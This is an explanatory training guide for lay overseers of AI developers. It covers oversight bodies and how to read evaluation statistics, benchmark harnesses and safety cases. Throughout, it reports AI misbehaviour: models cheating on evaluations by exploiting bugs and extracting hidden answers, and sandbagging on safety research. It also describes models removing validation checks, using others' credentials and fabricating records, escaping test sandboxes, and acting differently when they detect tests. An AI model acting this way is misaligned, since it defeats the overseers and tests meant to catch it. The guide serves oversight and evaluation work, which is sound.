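# Technical training for outside overseers of AI developers

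## Who oversees AI developers from outside, and what they are asked to judge

Outside overseers of AI developers supervise companies that build advanced AI systems, but do not belong to the companies' management. They sit on boards of directors, on those boards' safety committees, or on trusts that choose the directors. Part of their job is to judge whether a new model is safe enough to build and release, largely from technical documents written by the developer's own staff. Expert members hold their seats because of their technical knowledge of AI. Others made their careers in law, the army, central banking or public health. Overseers with no professional training in machine learning or AI safety are called lay overseers. Technical training is meant to let them follow the documents well enough to question their claims and act on the answers.

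Managers do a different job from overseers. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced its own oversight trust, it explained that a board of directors picks and supervises the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and that those leaders hire and manage everyone else. Managers train the models, commission the safety tests and propose the launch. Overseers read the results, question the managers and keep a few blunt powers in reserve, such as delaying a launch or replacing the chief executive, as OpenAI's board briefly did in 2023.

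An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or audits its controls and produces evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the terms published by one of the four, Apollo Research. Under those terms, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic has begun a similar arrangement with the consultancy Accenture, under which Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Staff at the developer must still read the evaluators' reports and decide how to respond.

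A regulator is a public authority that enforces law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will identify and contain catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. An overseer cannot fine anyone. Her authority comes from the company's charter and policies and covers only that company, but she can exercise it over a decision before the company acts on it.

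### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI adopt a new corporate structure and made its safety committee a central part of the agreement. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the business, OpenAI Group. The business is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, and its remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

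The committee became an independent oversight body of the board in September 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members: Zico Kolter, the chair, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony. The panel still had four members a year later, when O'Brien interviewed Kolter for the Associated Press in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025).

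Paul Christiano, who has since joined them, is a clear example of an expert member. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers), and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning AI systems with human interests. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in that role he would recuse himself from everything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is a non-voting observer on the board of the business. Kolter is not a member of that board either, but the agreement with California gives him full rights to attend its meetings and to see what it receives about AI safety decisions.

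Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for each major release, and together with the full board it can delay a launch until they have dealt with its concerns. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the committee oversees the result. The board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" (framework quoted in Stelling and colleagues).

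The committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders can't say how often it has used these powers. Kolter told O'Brien that it can request delays until certain mitigations are in place, but declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of the company, was cautiously optimistic about the arrangement, particularly if Kolter's group could hire its own staff.

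### Anthropic's trust and its board committee

Anthropic's outside overseers act indirectly, by electing and removing company directors. They sit on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for people with no financial interest in the company. The Trust gets this power from a special class of share that has no economic value. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, the Trust could appoint four of the seven directors, while the founders in effect controlled the other three.

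Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, gives the membership as of late October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science

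The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left it for a job in Anthropic's management. None of the other four trustees built a career in machine learning, although Stubbs uses AI tools daily in his research and has written about whether AI-assisted science can be reproduced. Christiano, one of the Trust's first five trustees, was an expert in the field.

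Anthropic said at the outset that it expected trustees to leave day-to-day decisions alone and attend to long-range questions, such as whether its leaders have an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks. Trustees do not approve models, but they do see technical material. Under the version of Anthropic's safety policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, which Anthropic has since replaced, the company sent the Trust its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and told it about a deployment decision before going ahead. A trustee therefore needs to understand enough to tell whether the directors she elects are asking good questions about those reports, which is arguably difficult for someone who could not ask the questions herself.

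Her power is also limited because all seven co-founders, acting with a majority of the voting shareholders, can dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over holding a model back for a couple of months of extra tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control.

The safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board is closer to the release decision. Reuters reported that the company's October 2026 share filing listed two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Neither man made his career in AI research, though Narasimhan presumably knows a good deal about regulators and clinical evidence.

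### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to. First, each company monitors its models during training and deployment. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and must "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

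That last duty is demanding because a committee member can't know that the company has remedied a problem without understanding what the problem was and what would count as a fix. Yet the four layers, as worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), do not require committee members to know anything about AI or take any training in it. An analysis in the National Law Review points out that the signatories also did not settle who is qualified to act as auditor, how the committee should operate, or what it must do when an auditor finds something serious. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes many of the same principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Congress could therefore write the gap into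 law or close it.

On 3 December 2026 officials and the companies (with SpaceX replacing xAI, which it now owns) agreed on dates. CNA (2026) reported that each company would form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have at most one month to work before that review, if the committee meets on schedule.

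For most of the signatories, such a committee would go beyond anything in their published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The study credited three developers with risk oversight by a board committee. OpenAI and the Korean company Naver each scored 90% on that criterion, and Anthropic scored 25%. Anthropic had no designated risk committee at the time, and received its score because its board approved its policy and received its reports. The other nine developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, scored 10% or less. The scores cover only published commitments, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less in practice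 than it has written down.

### What arrives on the table

Overseers work from five main kinds of document. Only one, the system card, is public. A developer publishes it with a model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The cards for GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, included the results of external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave.

A risk report is a developer's written assessment of the risks its models pose and how well its safeguards work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both split this assessment into two reports, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. In the first, the main question is usually whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

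A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list the usual lines of argument: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that the controls around it would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. Evidence for one argument does little to support another, so a reader has to identify which one the developer is making.

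An audit report describes what an external evaluator found when it checked a developer's controls. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures keep anyone safe. None of the twelve developers had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

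An incident report describes a failure of a model or safeguard and what the developer did next. By the time of the accord, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also reported incidents.

Some of what overseers read reaches them outside any formal procedure. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed addressed an open letter to the board and the Safety and Security Committee, among others. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reported that they called on the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, and that it agreed models need to stay open to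 monitoring. A lay member reading both statements would first have to learn what such monitoring involves, and then find out whether the company was losing its ability to do it.

### One release, from document to decision

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra went from first warning to public release in four weeks. On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal evaluations, the company concluded that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security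 requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A committee member who read the August statement had to recognize that "cannot rule out" describes the evidence as well as the model. The tests might have found the ability, or they might have been too weak to exclude it. The next step depends on which is true. According to the commentator Goryachev, the Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation.

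After more testing, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without anyone guiding each step. An overseer now had to judge the safeguards rather than the model. One safeguard varied by product. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the system might ask the user to review a flagged action, while for a program connected directly to the model, it would stop the task. Someone had to judge whether a user with bad intentions would approve the action, how often the flagging missed an attack, and who had tried to get round it. The framework requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it gives no number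 to check the answers against.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with a summary of the risks and protections in its *Safety overview* (2026). There seems to be no public record of a committee vote. There may not have been one, because the April 2025 framework leaves approval to the company's leadership, and a launch can apparently proceed unless the committee or the board steps in. The clearest evidence of the committee's work on a release is from 2024, when OpenAI stated that the committee had reviewed the criteria for launching the model o1 and the results of the safety evaluations. OpenAI released Astra two days after the public finding that it was at the Critical level. The committee may well have seen the evidence sooner, but a member who did not already know what a capability threshold was would have had very little time to learn.

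## Reading test results

An overseer who reads that a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, as OpenAI wrote of Astra, needs to judge how large the uncertainty is. Most figures in system cards and risk reports start as counts, such as the number of successes in a set of attempts. Checking a count mostly requires school-level arithmetic, but finding out how the testers produced it takes more persistence. The same model can get very different scores depending on what the testers accept as a success, which tools they give it, how hard they try to draw out its abilities, and whether it detects that it is being tested.

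### Ten attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks, called "cyber ranges", for models to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Soon afterwards, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

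A rise from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten is weak evidence that the success rate doubled, because ten attempts are a small sample. A model that succeeds 45% of the time in the long run will sometimes succeed three times in ten and sometimes six. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the count reasonably well. (Strictly, the method behind it produces ranges that contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.) The exact interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Any rate between 26% and 65% fits both results.

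Fisher's exact test checks the difference directly. The two versions together had 9 successes in 20 attempts. If they are equally able, luck alone decided which attempts succeeded. There are 167,960 ways to place 9 successes among 20 attempts, and 62,120 of them divide the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. The ratio, about 0.37, is the p-value. This means that luck alone would produce a gap at least this wide in more than a third of such comparisons. Ten attempts each are therefore too few to tell whether one version is better. The p-value doesn't show that the versions are equally good, or that there is a 37% chance that they are. With 30 successes in 100 and 60 in 100, the intervals would be about 21–40% and 50–70%, which would leave little doubt that the versions differ.

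AISI did have other grounds for calling the newer version stronger. That version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Measuring partial progress also gives more information about each attempt than recording a pass or a fail. On The Last Ones, the original version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

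Some decisions require a narrower interval than others. Three successes in ten runs prove that the model can carry out the whole attack, and an attacker who fails can try again. Even if the true success rate is 7%, the bottom of the interval, ten independent attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one success. At 30%, the chance is 97%. A board deciding whether to restrict such a model doesn't need to wait for a narrower interval. But if a manager cited a drop from 6 in 10 to 3 in 10 as proof that a new safeguard worked, the board would have good reason to ask for more runs.

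Before accepting any percentage, an overseer should ask how many attempts produced it and what range of true rates is consistent with it. Developers don't always publish the information needed to calculate that range. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked in Astra's system card for details of an internal test of how often the model makes things up. The card did not even give the number of test items.

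### When nothing went wrong

Many safety tests find no failures. For example, testers run a scenario 100 times, the model never misbehaves, and the report gives a failure rate of 0%. The rule of three is a quick way to estimate how high the true failure rate could still be. After no failures in *n* trials, it could be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 trials.

The derivation is short. A model with a failure rate of *p* gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 3%, the chance of 100 clean trials is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. At any higher rate a clean record would be a surprise of less than 1 in 20, and by the usual convention statisticians discard such rates. (The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20.)

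With a 3% failure rate, a product that handles a million tasks a day would fail 30,000 times daily. A model that fails on average once in 100 runs still has a 37% chance of completing a 100-run test with no failures. Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000.

The same reasoning applies when a model fails to show a dangerous ability. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed Cooling Tower. If it had ten attempts there, as it did on The Last Ones, its true success rate could have been as high as 26%. (The shortcut gives 30% for ten trials because it works best on larger samples.) AISI interpreted this result cautiously. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack the equipment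 itself.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A hundred rewordings of one prompt may be closer to a single trial than to a hundred. And some failures only happen in conditions that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes using AI "auditor agents" with a lot of computing power to search for such failures, changing the task after each try. These agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones. A search like this can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't show how often the failure happens in real use, because the auditor deliberately seeks out bad cases.

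An overseer who hears that a test found no failures should ask how many trials there were, how much they differed from one another, and whether anyone deliberately tried to find failures.

### What the testers count as a success

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is best known for its time horizons. To calculate one, it gives a model more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 50% time horizon of 11 hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 11 hours, though the model may finish much faster.

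In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

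| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The standard method counts cheating as a failure, which seems fair because the model has not done the task. But if the model could have done the task honestly, this understates its ability. Counting the exploit as a success credits a real skill, though probably not the one the task was designed to measure. Leaving those attempts out is less neutral than it sounds, because it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

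METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A trustee who saw "11.3 hours" beside "below Critical" in a briefing would naturally assume that the measurement supported the conclusion.

Test results can be unstable even without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little to establish its upper limit. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had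 not changed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned in November that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A time horizon also depends on the success rate used to define it. AISI reports horizons for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, so they can't be compared directly with METR's 50% figures.

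An overseer can ask the person presenting a test figure what it would be under another reasonable scoring rule. If the answer would change the decision, the overseer should also find out whether the testers chose their scoring rule before or after they saw the results.

### The software around the model

In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claimed a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both that score and a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same day. Both are correct. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers from one step to the next.

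ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two arrangements. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models, which preserve Astra's private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. On this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result on the Standard harness. The 99.9% was also the highest of six runs at different effort settings, and the other five ranged from 96.7% to 98.6%.

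OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) helps to show why memory makes such a difference. OpenAI staff examined why GPT-5.6 Sol was playing so badly and found that the benchmark's harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also began to delete the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra fit the same explanation.

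(Nor are these percentages shares of games won. They compare the model's efficiency with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.)

The score an overseer should use depends on what she wants to know. To see how far Astra had advanced on Sol, she needs scores from the same harness, and the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. Many outlets instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admitted that its launch coverage had done so. The 99.9% score is the better guide to what people could do with Astra after release, because any developer can switch on the features that produced it. Outsiders may get even better results with harnesses of their own. Nvidia built one that took another model, Claude Opus 5, from 30.2% to clearing every level.

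The version of the model tested can vary too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that some people had judged Mythos Preview no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Published scores can also change after a launch. TNW reports that archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement gave the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again.

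An overseer should ask whether the testers used the version that the company plans to release, with the tools and memory that real users will have. If a slide compares two models, she should check that both were tested with the same set-up. If she approved a launch based on draft results, she should ask which numbers have changed since.

### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out an ability a model may have. They can allow more attempts, write better prompts, build better tools or pay for more computing. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure proves only that these testers did not find it with the budget they had. If the testers made little effort, a failure is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

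When AISI measures time horizons in its cyber work, for example, it limits each task to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) and uses a simple harness, so that it can compare models over the years. It acknowledges that this setup understates what the models can do. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. On the cyber ranges, AISI allows 100 million tokens, and it found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

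Expert testers can also misjudge how soon models will pass a test. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI announced that two models had broken it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not cut short, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve runs is still a small sample, and the exact 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate runs from 74% to 100%, but even a 74% success rate on this test would be alarming.

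AISI called these results a minimum for the models' abilities. Better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. But parts of the set-up made the attack easier than a real one. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. The results therefore show the minimum the models can do on this network, but they are a poor forecast of how often the models would get into a well-defended company.

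When a developer reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the overseer should ask what the testers tried, how much they spent, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If it was, they stopped because of their budget, and an attacker may have a bigger budget and get a higher score.

### Models that notice the test

Even a generous budget won't help if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illicit shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made hardly any difference for the previous model,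 Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is real, a developer could report the 7% in good faith and be badly wrong about what the model does when it sees no sign of a test.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

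The models' behavior apparently depended on what they thought the test was for. In runs where they guessed correctly, they respected the warning 61.3% of the time. In runs where they thought it tested whether they could resist malicious instructions, they seem to have taken the warning for a trick, and the figure fell to 22.8%. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly, and that six models are a small sample. OpenAI adds that the models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. A ranking may therefore hold in real use even when the percentages don't, and an overseer cannot simply subtract a fixed amount from every score.

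Evaluation awareness makes good test results harder to trust than bad ones. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information, fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The training may have made o3 more honest, but it may also have made o3 better at recognising a test, and OpenAI acknowledged that this could confound the result. In its report on Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved overtly enough to get caught. It said that a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

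Tests of ability have the same problem, because a model may "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, considers this possible in tests of dangerous capabilities, whether the model is instructed by humans or acts on its own. Related underperformance has already appeared in ordinary research. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when OpenAI framed a coding task as safety research, and about 16% when it framed a matching task as capabilities work. The explanation may be innocent. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, suggested that the model treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing them openly. In most of the sessions where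 OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to hold back.

An overseer can learn only a limited amount from a count of the runs in which a model mentions being tested. She should still ask for the count and for the results of the remaining runs. A comparison with the model's behavior in real use would be better evidence, so she should ask whether the developer has made one and in which direction the results differed.

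### What an alarm is worth

Because tests can mislead, developers also use automatic monitors to check models as they work, and managers may cite the monitor as the reason a release is safe. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 is bad, and that the monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. A million runs would then produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
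| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, which is 0.9%. This share depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common bad runs are. When bad runs are this rare, even a small error rate on the good runs produces far more false alarms than correct ones. People who hear that a monitor catches 90% of bad runs can easily make the mistake of assuming that 90% of its alarms are right.

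Catching every bad run would barely improve the monitor, because just under 1% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting false alarms from 1% of good runs to 0.01% would raise the share to about 47%. The original monitor is still useful, since a run it flags is about 90 times as likely to be bad as a run picked at random, and a second, more careful check could start from the flagged runs. At ten minutes each, checking all 10,089 alarms would take one person nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year.

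The 90% also needs scrutiny, because developers can measure a catch rate only on misbehaviour they already know about. In most of the sessions where Astra first underperformed on safety research, OpenAI's monitors did not flag the underperformance as misalignment. An overseer could ask management to go through the last hundred alarms with her, including how many were right, who looked at each one, and how long that took. Then she should ask how anyone would find out about the bad runs that raised no alarm.

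## Reading risk reports and safety cases

When an overseer sees a test result, the developer is almost always using it to support a larger claim, usually that a model is safe enough to train, use or release. A safety case sets out the whole argument for such a claim, with evidence for each part. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

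Risk reports and system cards also contain safety arguments, though these are often more loosely structured. A lay overseer can find many weaknesses in these arguments without knowing how a model works, because gaps in reasoning are often visible in the text.

### The parts of a safety argument

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its evidence is that the model failed a set of laboratory-planning tasks. The argument connecting this evidence to the claim is that anyone making the weapon would have to complete tasks like these. The argument also depends on assumptions, for example that the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. If an assumption is false, the claim can be false even though all the evidence is accurate.

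To test an argument, a reader first writes down its claim with all its limits. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. The claim excluded threats in which people deliberately use the model to do harm. An overseer who told colleagues that "Opus 4.6 is low-risk" would have omitted that limit. A developer can also leave out a whole category of risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 report did not include cyberattacks among its core threat models.

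Next, the reader lists what must be true for the claim to hold. Some developers do part of this work themselves. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) into eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that "threat modeling is sufficient". The equivalent part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had topics as headings, such as "Prior expectations". The August version is easier to test because a topic can't be false.

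The reader then asks which evidence bears on each claim, and whether several pieces of evidence could fail together. In August, Anthropic claimed that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". It supported this with four narrower claims, two of which use the weaker phrase "somewhat unlikely". Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If two checks each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time and fail independently, both miss it only 4% of the time. If they fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising tests, both miss it close to 20% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

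The claim about threat modelling is probably the hardest to support, because no test can show that a developer has thought of every route to disaster. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

Finally, the reader looks for what a report leaves out. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with an internal review and an independent one by METR. Anthropic (2025) cut some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse models or were commercially sensitive, but it gave both reviewers the full text and asked them whether the cuts were appropriate. An overseer should ask for the same access and check when the evidence ends. The pilot report came out in late October but mostly covers evidence up to 20 August.

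### Testing one claim: has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up research in important fields, including AI itself, fast enough to threaten international security. The company had explained its reasoning two months earlier, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

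Anthropic claims in the July card that Opus 5 has not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. Since either condition is enough, Anthropic has to show that neither is met.

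| What must be true | Anthropic's evidence | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't replace the research staff | Staff used it daily before release, and it did not seem close to replacing them | Who made this judgement, about what work, and whether anyone disagreed |
| AI progress has not accelerated dramatically | An index of benchmark scores puts Opus 5 level with Mythos 5 | Whether the trend had already become steeper |
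| AI has not doubled the pace of Anthropic's own progress | Internal measures of productivity and AI use | The figures, most of which Anthropic keeps private |
| The version tested resembles the final model | Anthropic's assessment that an earlier snapshot was representative | What changed after the tests |

Anthropic calls daily use the most significant factor. This is reasonable because people who work with a model for weeks notice things that benchmarks miss. But these users are employees of the company that wants to release the model, and outsiders can't check their impressions.

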